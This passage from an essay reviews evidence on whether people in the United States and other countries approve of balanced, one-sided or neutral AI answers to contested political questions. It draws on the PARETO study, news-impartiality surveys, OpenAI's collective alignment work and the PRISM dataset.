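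The definition doesn't require an answer to present both sides, so in this respect it assumes less than a rubric that requires several perspectives. For example, if both parties to a dispute in a religious community wanted most to hear what a shared authority had ruled, an answer reporting the ruling would count as neutral.

This approach assumes that each side's approval should count equally, however many people are on that side and whether or not they are right. Stray defends this on the grounds that the people who hold the views have equal dignity, not that the views have equal merit. The 2026 study adds the practical reason that a society is better off with some sources of information that all sides trust. Someone who thinks the true view or the majority view should prevail has no reason to accept the equal weighting.

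Someone also has to decide which groups count as sides. Stray and colleagues suggest that if an answer has room for $k$ positions and the population is $n$, any like-minded group of at least $n/k$ people is entitled to representation. In a country where 10% of people approve of same-sex relationships, this rule would guarantee their view a place only in answers with room for at least ten positions.

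People can also approve of an answer that is false. Stray and colleagues expect misleading arguments to lose approval because the side they misrepresent will object. That seems plausible when both sides know the subject well, but less so when both hold the same false belief. Stray and colleagues leave the matter to future research.

### How the survey worked

The 20 issues were American policy questions that depend heavily on values. For example, the survey asked whether to tax companies' carbon emissions, not whether the climate is changing. Most participants took liberal positions on some issues and conservative positions on others.

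For each issue, the team took ten questions from Reddit posts and edited them lightly. They ranged from neutral ("Should Abortion be legal?") to charged ("Why isn't affirmative action racist?"). The team collected eight answers to each of the 200 questions, each around 150 words or fewer. Five were ordinary answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick, all since superseded. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer for each side, stating that side's arguments as facts. It then condensed those two into a balanced answer with a short opening, a paragraph of equal length for each side, and a closing paragraph on the trade-offs. The order of the sides varied.

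Each participant read one answer on each of four issues, without knowing which model had written it, and rated how much they agreed with seven statements about it. The main results use the statement "I approve of this AI response", scored from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 1 for "strongly agree", with "neither agree nor disagree" as 0.5 and "agree" as 0.75. A score of 0.68 therefore means the average rating was a little below "agree", not that 68% of people approved.

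The table shows the average scores across all 20 issues. The last column is calculated from the other two and gives the score from an audience split evenly between the sides.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Evenly mixed audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.685 |
| Claude, ordinary | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| GPT, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Gemini, ordinary | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.655 |
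| Llama, ordinary | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.645 |
| Arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Grok, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.605 |

Equal approval is not enough. The two sides' scores for Grok's ordinary answers were only 0.01 apart, the same gap as for the balanced answers, but both sides liked the balanced answers more. Based on these averages, the frontier consists of the balanced answers, both kinds of one-sided answer, and the ordinary answers from Claude and GPT. Of these, the balanced answers come closest to equal approval.

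Stray and colleagues compared the answers issue by issue. The balanced answer was on the frontier for 17 of the 20 issues and came closest to equal approval for 12, while no other kind of answer came closest for more than three. The balanced answer's count was still 12 when they measured imbalance by the ratio of the two sides' scores, or when they chose the answer with the highest score from its less satisfied side.

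Every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides. The best answers on hate speech and school vouchers reached 0.70, while abortion and healthcare were harder. In 2025, Stray guessed that the best answer on whether the war in Gaza was a genocide might win approval from only 20% of each side. Answers on the American issues did much better, but none of those issues involved a current war.

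### Balance as a compromise

Each side prefers answers that argue its own case, rating them about 0.06 higher than balanced answers, but it rates answers that argue the other case about 0.21 lower than balanced ones. In an evenly mixed audience, balanced answers therefore score about 0.075 higher on average than either kind of one-sided answer.

Training a model to raise average approval among evenly divided raters would produce balanced answers even if none of the raters held the liberal-procedural norm. A preference for balance in pooled ratings can therefore be a compromise between people who would each rather hear their own side. If the developer could give everyone the answer for their own side, average approval would rise to about 0.745.

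The result also depends on the mix of raters. Suppose that, compared with a balanced answer, a one-sided answer gains $g$ with its own side and loses $l$ with the other. It then has the higher average if its side's share of the audience is greater than

$$\frac{l}{g+l} = \frac{0.21}{0.06+0.21} \approx 78\%.$$

A developer whose raters were 85% conservative on an issue would therefore get higher average approval with conservative answers. Balanced answers would still do better on maximum equal approval, because that measure doesn't depend on how many raters are on each side.

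People probably value something about balanced answers beyond seeing their own view in them. If readers scored a balanced answer at the average of their scores for an answer on their side and one on the other side, it would get about 0.61. Balanced answers scored about 0.07 higher than that among readers on both sides. Tone may explain some of the difference, since the one-sided answers presented contested claims as facts and the balanced answers were less assertive.

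Participants rated answers that argued only their own side as about as fair as balanced answers, with a difference of at most 2%. Ratings on all seven statements also rose and fell together. Stray and colleagues conclude that the statements measure a single thing, ideologically motivated approval. A participant's rating of a balanced answer as fair may therefore show little more than that they didn't mind it.

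GPT-5.4-mini sorted participants' comments by the reasons people gave. Among comments on balanced answers that people liked, 66% praised the balance and 40% praised impartiality even where it went against the participant's own view. Only 9% praised the answer for taking a reasoned stance, compared with 26% of comments on well-liked one-sided answers. One participant liked a Grok answer on gun control because it stated its position immediately and without softening it.

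Some people evidently appreciate a verdict. On average, though, people rated a confident argument for the side they opposed lowest of all, below an even survey of both sides. This suggests that not many wanted a verdict regardless of which side it favored.

Age, sex, ethnicity and employment made almost no difference to ratings after controlling for the issue, the question and the participant's side. This suggests that approval of AI answers varies little between these groups in the United States, though their approval of balance in particular might still differ. The analysis did not cover religion.

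PARETO also can't measure an evaluator gap, because each participant saw only one answer per issue and never chose between two. None of the answers was written to hedge or refuse, so the study doesn't compare balanced answers with hedges or refusals. The balanced answers all had the same compact format, and a longer answer with several positions, or one that weighed the evidence, might have scored differently.

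### Where balance costs the most approval

Averaged over all issues, each side's approval of balanced answers was less than 10% lower than its approval of answers that argued its own case. The gap was larger among conservatives on abortion (26%) and among liberals on moving money from the police to social services (14%).

At the average loss, a one-sided answer had higher average approval than a balanced one only when at least about 78% of the audience was on its side. With a 26% loss, if the other side's reaction stayed at the average, an answer against abortion would have the higher average approval once about half the audience opposed abortion. A balanced answer would then lose almost as much approval from one side as it gained from the other.

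Stray and colleagues think the large losses occurred because people disapproved of including the other side at all. They reason that the answers can't have been biased, since each side always got one paragraph. But paragraphs of equal length can differ in strength, and the researchers acknowledge elsewhere that people might find the arguments chosen for their side weak. Weak arguments are unlikely to explain the whole loss, though, because each paragraph shortened a full answer that the same side had rated highly. The result may have depended heavily on how well GPT-5.4 condensed those answers.

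Some comments fit their explanation very well. A participant who read a balanced answer on school vouchers wrote that "There are not two sides of this coin" and that voucher supporters were simply wrong. This participant was on the liberal side of the issue, so conservatives are not the only ones who object to balance.

Such comments were rare, however. Participants gave very low ratings to only 4% of balanced answers, compared with 14% of one-sided answers. Of the comments on those low-rated balanced answers, 10% complained of false balance, or about 15 comments across roughly 3,700 balanced answers rated. This count would miss any milder objections from participants who gave middling ratings.

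The participants were also judging answers to other people's questions. Someone who has just asked an angry question about abortion may be less patient with a summary of both sides. PARETO provides some evidence of this, though weak, because answers to charged questions received lower approval than answers to neutral ones, especially the models' ordinary answers.

### Asking a model to be neutral

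In a larger American study, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models and asked people to judge how slanted the answers were, rather than whether they approved of them (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). The 10,007 participants compared anonymous answers in pairs and made 180,126 judgements (Polarization Research Lab, 2025, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*). On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left.

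Westwood, Grimmer and Hall then instructed models to take a neutral stance. People saw less slant in the resulting answers and considered them better, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. Because the researchers changed the instruction, this is better evidence that neutrality improves ratings than a correlation between seeming neutral and being liked would be.

It is less clear which part of the new answers people liked. Harrison reports that these answers more often contained words such as "balance", "complex" and "careful". In one example, a Google model gave strong arguments for and against the death penalty, but also hedged by stressing uncertainty and ended by saying there was no consensus. People may have liked the arguments for both sides, the cautious tone or both, and a developer who wanted to reward only the useful part would need to know which.

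According to Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, Democrats, Republicans and independents also gave much higher quality ratings to answers they judged unslanted than to those they judged slanted, even towards their own party. This seems to contradict PARETO, in which people preferred answers for their own side.

The two results can both be right, because they define "slanted" differently. The researchers decided which answers were one-sided in PARETO, while the raters decided in Hall's comparison, and people rarely call an answer slanted if they think it is correct. A conservative who found a conservative answer reasonable might well have marked it as unslanted. Hall's finding shows that people dislike answers they perceive as slanted, but they may not perceive slant in answers they agree with.

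Free Systems also reports that AI models' judgements of political bias often differ from those of the American public. An AI evaluator could therefore apply the same norm of neutrality as the public and still reward answers that the public considers slanted.

### Arguing with a neutral chatbot

Reading one balanced answer is different from talking to a model that keeps declining to take sides. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 336 Americans discuss the military budget with one of three chatbots. One argued for cuts, one argued for increases, and one had instructions to stay neutral and ask balanced questions. Participants rated their preferred level of defence spending from 1 to 8 before and after a conversation of at least six exchanges.

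Thirty-five conservatives talked to the neutral chatbot. Wise and colleagues describe the nine who argued for higher spending as the most argumentative, with some resorting to name-calling. Of the 60 conservative men in the study, eight were confrontational, mainly with the neutral chatbot and the one that argued for cuts. Wise and colleagues think the neutral chatbot provoked them by refusing to align with their views.

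That may be part of the explanation, but the chatbot may also have been less neutral than it was instructed to be. Participants' preferred spending fell by an average of 0.25 points after they talked to it, compared with 0.44 points for the chatbot that argued for cuts. Neither the 0.25-point fall nor the difference between the two falls was statistically significant. Several of the conservatives quoted were responding to the idea of spending more on education and healthcare. If the chatbot raised these as alternatives to defence, those conservatives may have been objecting to a slant they saw in its questions.

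Liberals argued too, but mostly with a chatbot that opposed them. Of the 62 who talked to the chatbot that favoured higher spending, 32 stuck firmly to their position, and some scolded it. Wise and colleagues report no similar hostility among the 68 liberals who talked to the neutral chatbot.

The key group of nine people is too small to estimate how common the reaction is, though the observation is worth following up. The write-up also reports that no conservatives hardened their views after talking to the neutral chatbot, but then describes one who did. Of the 514 people recruited, 178 dropped out or did not complete the required steps, and the people most annoyed by neutrality may have been among them.

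### Why even-handedness can put people off

Psychologists have studied several reactions that could explain these exceptions. The reader objects to something different in each, so what a developer could do about the objection also differs.

Linda Skitka studies moral conviction, the sense that a view is a matter of right and wrong and not just a preference. If two people oppose school vouchers equally strongly, one because vouchers seem wasteful and the other because they seem unjust, only the second has a moral conviction. In 2005, Skitka, Christopher Bauman and Edward Sargis published an experiment in which small groups had to agree on a procedure for resolving a disputed issue. When members disagreed and held their views with moral conviction, the groups were less cooperative and found it harder to settle on a procedure.

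A balanced answer also treats the question as one that readers should decide after hearing both cases. Someone with a strong moral conviction may see no reason to decide it that way, however fairly the answer treats them. This could explain the result on abortion if opponents hold their views with more moral conviction than supporters do. PARETO didn't measure conviction, so its data can't confirm this. If moral conviction is the main reason, better wording wouldn't help much.

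Weighing costs and benefits can also cause offence. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) studied "taboo trade-offs", which set a sacred value such as a child's life against an ordinary one such as money. In one experiment, 228 people read about a hospital director deciding whether to pay for a five-year-old boy's liver transplant. In some versions the alternative was to save the hospital money, and in others it was to save another child, which made the choice tragic but not taboo. People thought better of a director who took a long time over the tragic choice, but worse of one who took a long time over the taboo choice, even if he finally saved the boy.

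PARETO's balanced answers all ended with a paragraph on trade-offs. A reader who believes that a foetus is a child could find it taboo to weigh the child's life against the mother's income, but would find it tragic to weigh it against the mother's life. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, notes that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as tragic or routine. A developer could therefore test whether conservatives object less to a balanced answer on abortion if it leaves out the closing paragraph or describes a conflict between two serious duties.

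The comments only slightly support this explanation. In 7% of comments on strongly disliked balanced answers, people complained that the answer had treated a moral question like a cost-benefit calculation, compared with 6% for the other kinds of disliked answer.

Other readers may accept balance in principle but not see it in the answer. People with strong views tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against their side, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. In an experiment published in 1985, Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students the same American television reports on the 1982 massacre in two Beirut refugee camps. Each group thought the reports were biased in favour of the other side.

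PARETO's comments fit this pattern well. Of the comments on strongly disliked balanced answers, 45% complained that the answer was one-sided or unbalanced, more than four times the share that complained of false balance. These participants apparently wanted balance and thought they hadn't received it. Some may have been right, if GPT-5.4 wrote a weak paragraph for their side. The comments are pooled across all 20 issues, so they don't show what upset conservatives about the answers on abortion. But they suggest that rejecting the idea of two sides is only one reason people dislike a balanced answer, and perhaps not the most common.

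People may also distrust someone who declines to take a side. Silver and Shaw (2022), in *When and Why “Staying out of It” Backfires*, had 301 people read about a public figure who was asked about abortion, Confederate statues or kneeling during the national anthem. The figure replied that the issue was "very complex" and that they couldn't take a side. Participants guessed the figure's real opinion on a scale from −3 (strongly liberal) to +3 (strongly conservative). The average guess was +1.11 when the figure was speaking to a liberal audience and −0.89 when the audience was conservative. In both cases, participants assumed that the figure was hiding disagreement with the audience.

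Across 11 experiments with 4,383 participants, Silver and Shaw found that people could trust speakers who declined to take sides even less than those who openly disagreed with them. The distrust appeared only when declining seemed strategic. People did not distrust speakers who seemed to hold genuinely moderate views or had no reason to manage their image.

Gabrielle Adams, Rachel Ruttan and Katherine DeCelles found a similar pattern in a newer set of 11 studies. In one, 600 people rated the morality of a colleague who supported, opposed or was neutral about increasing immigration, and they rated the neutral colleague as poorly as one who disagreed with them (Kelly, 2026, *Staying neutral can hurt your reputation, study finds*). In another, people saw a neutral dinner guest as conflict-avoidant, strategic, apathetic and indecisive.

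The Rotman School of Management reports that participants in the same research responded differently to people who opted out of the conversation altogether, rating them as favourably as people who agreed with them. In Silver and Shaw's results, by contrast, declining to weigh in aroused suspicion. The difference may be due to the wording, or to whether somebody had pressed the speaker for an opinion. Neither set of results applies easily to a model's refusals, which users of Chatbot Arena marked down heavily.

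Neutral people thus did about as badly as opponents, while PARETO's balanced answers scored around 0.2 higher than answers for the opposing side. One likely reason is that the people in these scenarios only announced their neutrality, whereas a balanced answer explains the dispute, which is useful even to a reader who would have preferred support. People may also expect a colleague, but not a machine, to have convictions about immigration.

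Suspicion of motives could still affect AI products more than PARETO suggests. Its participants didn't know which company's model had written an answer, so they had little reason to look for a commercial motive. Users of a real product know whose it is, and some believe the company leans left or wants to offend nobody. If Silver and Shaw are right, such users may take a balanced answer as a way of hiding the company's opinion. Showing people the same balanced answers with and without the developer's name would test this.

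## Do people in different countries want neutral answers?

PARETO recruited only Americans, so it can't show whether people elsewhere like balanced answers as much. The largest international samples come from surveys about news, not AI, and people may want different things from news and from AI. Someone who wants neutral news may still want a clear opinion when asking an AI for advice.

### Impartial news in 38 countries

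Between February and May 2017, the Pew Research Center asked 41,953 people in 38 countries whether it is ever acceptable for a news organisation to favour one political party over others when reporting the news. *Publics Globally Want Unbiased News Coverage* (Mitchell, Simmons and colleagues, 2018) reports that a median of 75% across the countries answered "never acceptable" and 20% "sometimes acceptable". Clear majorities chose "never" in 35 of the 38 countries. The table shows 13 countries, chosen to cover the full range.

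| Country | Never acceptable | Sometimes acceptable | "Never" among those who chose either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 89% | 7% | 93% |
| Lebanon | 87% | 12% | 88% |
| Jordan | 80% | 14% | 85% |
| United States | 78% | 20% | 80% |
| Turkey | 75% | 18% | 81% |
| Venezuela | 71% | 22% | 76% |
| Nigeria | 68% | 26% | 72% |
| Russia | 63% | 27% | 70% |
| Brazil | 60% | 27% | 69% |
| Vietnam | 57% | 25% | 70% |
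| Philippines | 52% | 41% | 56% |
| Israel | 47% | 43% | 52% |
| India | 25% | 41% | 38% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. India is the only country where more people chose "sometimes" than "never", and a third of Indians expressed no opinion. Many people in Vietnam and Brazil also chose neither answer, so support for "never" looks weaker than it is in all three countries.

These figures contradict the claim that only liberal societies value impartiality, at least between political parties. In 2017 Vietnam was a one-party state, and Jordan's king appointed the prime minister. Yet Jordanians were slightly more likely than Americans to say "never", and Vietnamese people who chose an answer were about as likely to say it as Brazilians. The three countries with the weakest support, India, Israel and the Philippines, all held competitive elections.

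Vietnam is the weakest evidence of these cases because it has only one legal party. People there can say that news should never favour one party over others and still accept news that never criticises the government. The figures from Jordan, Russia and Venezuela are better evidence because each country had several parties.

Even in those countries, the question covers only part of the liberal-procedural norm. Pew asked about fairness between political parties, but not about whether the news should let its audience draw their own conclusions. A Jordanian who wants the news to be fair to every party could also want it to treat blasphemy as plainly wrong. The wording may also understate support for impartiality in general, since anyone who could think of one justified exception had a reason to choose "sometimes".

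The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, at the University of Oxford, studied a standard close to even-handedness in news. *Do people want impartial news?*, a podcast episode on its 2021 research, contrasts news that takes a particular perspective with news that presents a range of views and lets the public decide between them. A clear majority of people across countries thought that news outlets should reflect a range of views and try to be neutral (Faulconbridge, *People want trusted news, Reuters Institute says*, 2021). The institute's *Impartiality is still key for news audiences* (2021) adds that this held across age groups.

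The article also cautions that people say this "at least when asked about it in surveys", and notes the growth of opinion-led television in the style of Fox News and MSNBC. That growth is compatible with the survey answers. Craig Robertson, a researcher at the institute, says in the podcast that people accept partisan voices but clearly distinguish them from the news. If so, people who treat a chatbot as a source of news would want it to be neutral, while those who treat it as a commentator or a friend might not.

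In early 2021, the Reuters Institute commissioned focus groups and interviews in Brazil, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States to find out what people mean by impartiality. Its report, *The relevance of impartial news in a polarised world*, found that most participants wanted to hear a range of views, especially on politics and other serious topics, but thought it risky to give extreme ones exposure. So they shared part of the critique of false balance, and an answer that gave every position equal space would not have satisfied them. All four countries are democracies, so these interviews can't extend the test based on Pew's figures.

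### Who dissents

The clearest divide within countries is education. In 11 of the 38 countries, people with more education were significantly more likely to say that favouring a party is never acceptable. The gaps were largest in Latin America, at more than 20 points in Mexico, Colombia and Brazil. Among Mexicans with at least a secondary education, 79% said "never", compared with 56% of those with less. Some of the gap may come from people with less education choosing neither answer, but the gap still matters for the AI studies below, whose participants mostly had to read English and work online. A survey of only the more educated Mexicans would have overstated the national figure of 65% by 14 points.

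People who agree that news should be impartial differ on whether their own country's news is. Across the countries surveyed, a median of 52% thought their media reported different political positions fairly, the lowest of the four ratings Mitchell and colleagues collected. Those who insisted on impartiality were often more dissatisfied. Among Americans who said that favouring a party is never acceptable, 57% thought the media reported political positions poorly, compared with 31% of those who said it is sometimes acceptable. In Jordan the figures were 56% and 33%.

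Opinions about media fairness also depended on whether people supported the governing parties. In Sweden, 82% of people who identified with those parties thought the media covered political issues fairly, compared with 58% of other Swedes. Government supporters were more satisfied than others in most countries, but less satisfied in the United States and Israel. The Reuters Institute also found that committed partisans tend to consider traditional coverage unfair, especially where debates about politics or social justice are deeply polarised.

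An AI developer could therefore see the same model get different fairness scores in two countries where people want the same thing from it. A low score might mean that people don't want balance, that they want it but think the model lacks it, or that their party lost the last election. The hostile media effect described earlier would lead people to think the model lacks balance even if its answers were well balanced.

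### OpenAI's survey of about 1,000 people

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports how people in 19 countries ranked AI answers. OpenAI wanted to compare their views with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Participants, who did not read the Model Spec, each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts where the best behaviour was debatable. They ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their ranking. OpenAI generated three of the answers to cover different realistic opinions about how best to reply, and took the fourth from GPT-4o.

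A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. It was in effect an LLM judge with a very long rubric, so its agreement with the participants helps show whether AI evaluators reward what people want. When the judge was GPT-5 Thinking, participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on the principles of honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

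The 80% agreement is weaker evidence of broad support for OpenAI's rules than it looks. It is an average over many kinds of prompt, and if OpenAI counted agreement over pairs of answers, guessing would already give 50%. Contested questions fall mostly under political content, one of the areas where people and the judge disagreed most. As in Pew's survey, people seem to agree more on principles such as objectivity than on how to apply them.

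OpenAI does not say in which direction people disagreed on politics. It does say that participants judged each prompt without weighing wider risks, such as large-scale targeted political persuasion. This suggests that at least some of them wanted the model to do more than the rules allow, such as write persuasive political material. They would then be objecting to refusals and restrictions, which would be weak evidence about whether people like balanced answers.

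OpenAI acknowledges that the Model Spec leaves much open, and that the judge's earlier training on human preference data probably influenced how it interpreted the document. OpenAI gives the example of the rule that a model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, which can lead to quite different rankings depending on how one reads it. Some of the 80% may therefore reflect what the judge had already learned about people's preferences rather than the Model Spec itself.

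OpenAI's announcement gives no results by country. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and the average could easily hide a country whose participants disagreed with the judge. OpenAI says that disagreements among participants can reveal cultural divides "where no single default will satisfy everyone", and leaves studying these divides to future research. It has published the data, so other researchers can look for them.

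### What people ask for in their own words

PRISM is a public dataset of what people say they want from AI and how they rate its answers. Researchers collected it in late 2023 from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries. For one question, participants imagined they were instructing an AI model and described, in two to five sentences, what it should and shouldn't do. The question didn't mention neutrality, so anyone who brought it up did so unprompted.

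*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) sorted the replies by the values they expressed. Truthfulness was the most common, at 49%. About 18% of participants rejected an AI that is biased or tries to influence its users, more than rejected any other trait. Only 12 of 1,500 people wanted an AI with this kind of influence. Another 10% asked for different sources or several viewpoints, and one person objected to that.

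People who mentioned the subject almost always wanted neutrality, but most didn't mention it. By this count, the two groups together made up at most 28% of participants. The real share is probably higher, because many people who asked for truth also asked for a "neutral" or "objective" model, and because people often leave out what they take for granted. The sorting was also uncertain, since two people who independently coded a tenth of the replies reached only moderate agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.49).

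Many of the people who rejected influence wanted the AI to leave decisions to them, which is the liberal-procedural norm in ordinary language. Others worried about bias, some from a "woke/liberal" viewpoint and some from a white, male, Eurocentric one. One participant wanted impartiality because powerful countries with big economies have so much influence. People can therefore demand neutrality as a defence against Western dominance, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that neutrality is simply a Western export.

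Participants who wanted truthful answers differed over how balanced those answers should be. Some wanted the model to present all sides so that they could form their own opinions. Others wanted expert consensus, or facts from peer-reviewed science. A smaller group wanted the truth even if it was unpopular or politically incorrect. On a question like the causes of climate change, an answer that gave both sides equal weight might please the first group, but it would fail the second for the reasons critics of false balance give. An evaluator scoring answers for "truthfulness" would have to choose between these standards.

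People also disagreed about guardrails that restrict what a model may say. Of the 162 participants who mentioned them, 106 wanted them, 38 opposed them and 18 had mixed feelings. Opponents called the results "watered down" or a form of censorship, and one participant from the wider sample said a model should never refuse to discuss a topic. These complaints are about refusals and softened answers, so someone who makes them could still be happy with a balanced answer that states each case bluntly.

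Very few participants asked for religious guidance. One wanted answers that matched their religious viewpoints, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found a wish for a devout AI in only five replies. Perhaps few people look to a machine for religious rulings. It may also be that people who would want such rulings rarely work in English for online research platforms, in which case PRISM would miss the group most likely to object to balance.

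### Differences between regions and groups

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale compared participants across cultural regions, controlling for characteristics such as age, gender and education. The table shows the coefficients for the regional differences they highlight, in percentage points.

| Region | Wish | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | Several viewpoints or sources | 8 points lower |
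| Latin America | Truthfulness | 13 points lower |
| Germanic Europe | Prudence | 21 points higher |
| Central and Eastern Europe | Customisation | 9 points higher |
| Nordic countries | Customisation | 19 points higher |

Participants from sub-Saharan Africa were less likely to ask for several viewpoints, although the difference could be anywhere from about 1 to 15 points. In Pew's survey, though, majorities in all six sub-Saharan countries said the news should never favour a political party. These results can both be true, because people may support impartiality when asked about it without thinking to request it themselves.

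"Prudence" covers admitting uncertainty, asking clarifying questions and considering several options or viewpoints. Overall, 18% of participants expressed this preference, the closest in the study to a wish for hedged answers. But they wanted a model to admit what it doesn't know, not to be vague where it could be specific. The strong result for Germanic Europe may reflect a German scepticism about machines, which Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe by quoting earlier work. They don't explain the other regional differences.

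None of the highlighted differences concerns the wish for an AI that doesn't push a view. This only weakly supports the hypothesis that people in different regions want neutrality to a similar degree. The analysis was exploratory and compared many groups on 13 values, so some differences would appear by chance and some real ones would go unnoticed.

Education mattered here, as it did in Pew's survey. People with a graduate or professional degree were about 7 points more likely to ask for several viewpoints and 12 points more likely to ask for prudence. They were also less interested in politeness and friendliness. Together with Pew's figures for Latin America, this suggests that highly educated raters would make balance look more popular than it is. Men cared less than women about politeness and friendly support, and they were more hostile to guardrails on one of two measures.

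### Do people reward what they ask for?

People might ask for several viewpoints and then give higher marks to answers that agree with them. PRISM can partly test this, because its participants first rated how important various qualities were to them and then talked to AI models. In each conversation, up to four models answered the same opening message, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 of these answers, scored by 1,396 participants. Roughly a third of the conversations were about a controversial topic.

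The next table compares how important people said each quality was in general with how important they said it had been when they chose their favourite answer. Both columns show averages on scales up to 100.

| Quality of the answer | Important in general | Important in the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and relevant | 89.6 | 82.6 |
| Factual and informative | 88.7 | 79.4 |
| Well written and coherent | 86.8 | 82.6 |
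| Safe | 80.5 | 72.1 |
| Summarises several viewpoints or worldviews | 76.0 | 66.0 |
| Creative | 69.8 | 62.1 |
| Reflects my values or culture | 54.2 | 67.0 |

When asked in general, people put getting several viewpoints 22 points ahead of having their own values reflected. When they explained real choices, the gap disappeared, and reflecting their values was the only quality that became more important. Part of this change may come from the option to mark a quality as not applicable, which people used most often for values and viewpoints in ordinary conversations. That would leave the participants for whom values had mattered. Still, one would expect this pattern if people endorse balance in principle but are drawn to agreement in practice.

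The scores give mixed evidence. Chen and colleagues measured balance by counting phrases such as "some people argue", "critics" and "both sides". When participants later compared two answers from the same model, these phrases made practically no difference to the score. The effect was not noticeably larger among participants who said that several viewpoints were important to them. These participants did, however, give higher scores to models that other participants had judged good at summarising several viewpoints.

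One explanation is that counting phrases is a poor way to measure balance. An answer can contain "critics" and "both sides" and still treat one position badly, and these phrases were only weakly related to whether readers felt they had got several viewpoints. If this is right, people do reward the balance they ask for, but they recognise it by something other than stock phrases. Training a model to use more of those phrases would do little to raise these raters' scores.

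Cautious phrases, such as "it is important to note" or advice to consult a professional, also had almost no average effect on scores. Some people may have liked them and others disliked them, which would average out. But answers scored about 2 points lower for each standard deviation increase in refusals and disclaimers, after controlling for length, the model and other features.

The penalty for refusals and disclaimers was more than a point smaller in conversations about controversial topics. People may be more willing to accept a refusal on a contested question. But the measure also counts statements such as "as an AI language model, I do not have personal opinions", which the models of 2023 often put before a good survey of both sides. The smaller penalty may therefore come from balanced answers that opened with a disclaimer. PRISM's scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations,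 so someone would have to read the answers.

Chen and colleagues searched participants' written comments for complaints that a model had refused, dodged the question or declined to take a side, and found that only 3% of participants had made one. Their search rules missed most requests for longer or shorter answers, so they probably missed some of these complaints too. Even if the true figure were several times higher, most participants would not have objected to a model for withholding its opinion. The study doesn't break any of these results down by country.

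### How far the evidence reaches

Pew interviewed an average of about 1,100 people per country, far more than the AI studies did. If a third of OpenAI's 1,000 participants lived in the United States, the other 18 countries had an average of about 37 each. The analysis by Chen and colleagues covered PRISM participants in 35 countries, an average of 40 per country. Since PRISM included samples designed to represent the American and British populations, most of the other countries must have had fewer than 40.

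Samples of this size can reveal only very large differences. Suppose $n$ people in each of two countries choose between a balanced and a one-sided answer, and about 60% choose the balanced one. The margin of error for the difference between the countries is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4}{n}}.$$

With 37 people per country, the margin is about 22 percentage points. A study of that size would detect the 30-point difference in the invented example at the start, but could easily miss a difference of 15 points. Having each person judge several pairs helps somewhat, but recruiting more people helps more, because one person's judgements tend to be similar. With one judgement per person, a study would need about 740 people per country to reduce the margin to 5 points.

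These studies required participants to know English, a problem that larger samples of the same kind of people would not solve. OpenAI's participants had to read English, although they could explain their choices in their own language, and PRISM recruited English-speaking crowdworkers. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that PRISM covers little of the global South. In a country where few people speak English, those who do are likely to be better educated and more exposed to Western media than those who don't, and therefore more likely to share the expectations of Western developers. If so, these studies would understate the differences between countries.

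The choice of answers also limits the results, because raters can only reward answers they see. PRISM's participants saw whatever the models wrote. If all four models declined to take a side on abortion, a participant who preferred a verdict could not choose one, and a high score for the best of four similar answers would be weak evidence that the participant wanted that kind of answer. OpenAI partly avoided this problem by generating answers that reflected different opinions about how to reply, but it did not report which answers took a side.

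The questions can also favour balance. The seven qualities in the table above include summarising several viewpoints, but giving a clear verdict isn't among them. A participant who wanted a firm answer could only give "summarising several viewpoints" a low rating, and so could one who didn't care either way. Asking people to rate both qualities, or to choose between them as the Reuters Institute did for news, would be fairer to those who reject balance as a norm.

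None of these studies compared balanced, hedged, refusing and one-sided answers to the same contested questions across countries. The news surveys cover many countries but don't involve AI answers. The AI studies use real answers but don't report how people in each country rated the four kinds of answer. As a result, none of these findings is enough to calculate an evaluator gap for balanced answers in any country.

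## Which traditions value balance, and which expect a verdict?

The liberal-procedural norm is only one reason to want a balanced answer. People may also want one because they think each side holds part of the truth, or because they dislike open quarrels. Among those who want a verdict, some think a qualified authority owes them one, while others think staying neutral about an injustice helps it continue. Many in this last group are liberals, so you can predict less than you might expect about the kind of answer someone wants from whether they are a liberal.

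### Looking for truth on both sides

In *Culture, Dialectics, and Reasoning About Contradiction*, Peng and Nisbett (1999) tested whether Chinese and American people respond differently to contradiction. They expected Chinese participants to look for a "middle way" that keeps something from each side, and Americans to decide which side was right.

In one experiment, 32 Chinese and 34 American graduate students, all living in Michigan, wrote about two everyday conflicts. Peng and Nisbett counted a response as dialectical if it considered both sides and tried to reconcile them through compromise. On a clash of values between mothers and daughters, 72% of the Chinese responses were dialectical, compared with 26% of the American ones. On a conflict between schoolwork and having fun, the figures were about 50% and 12%.

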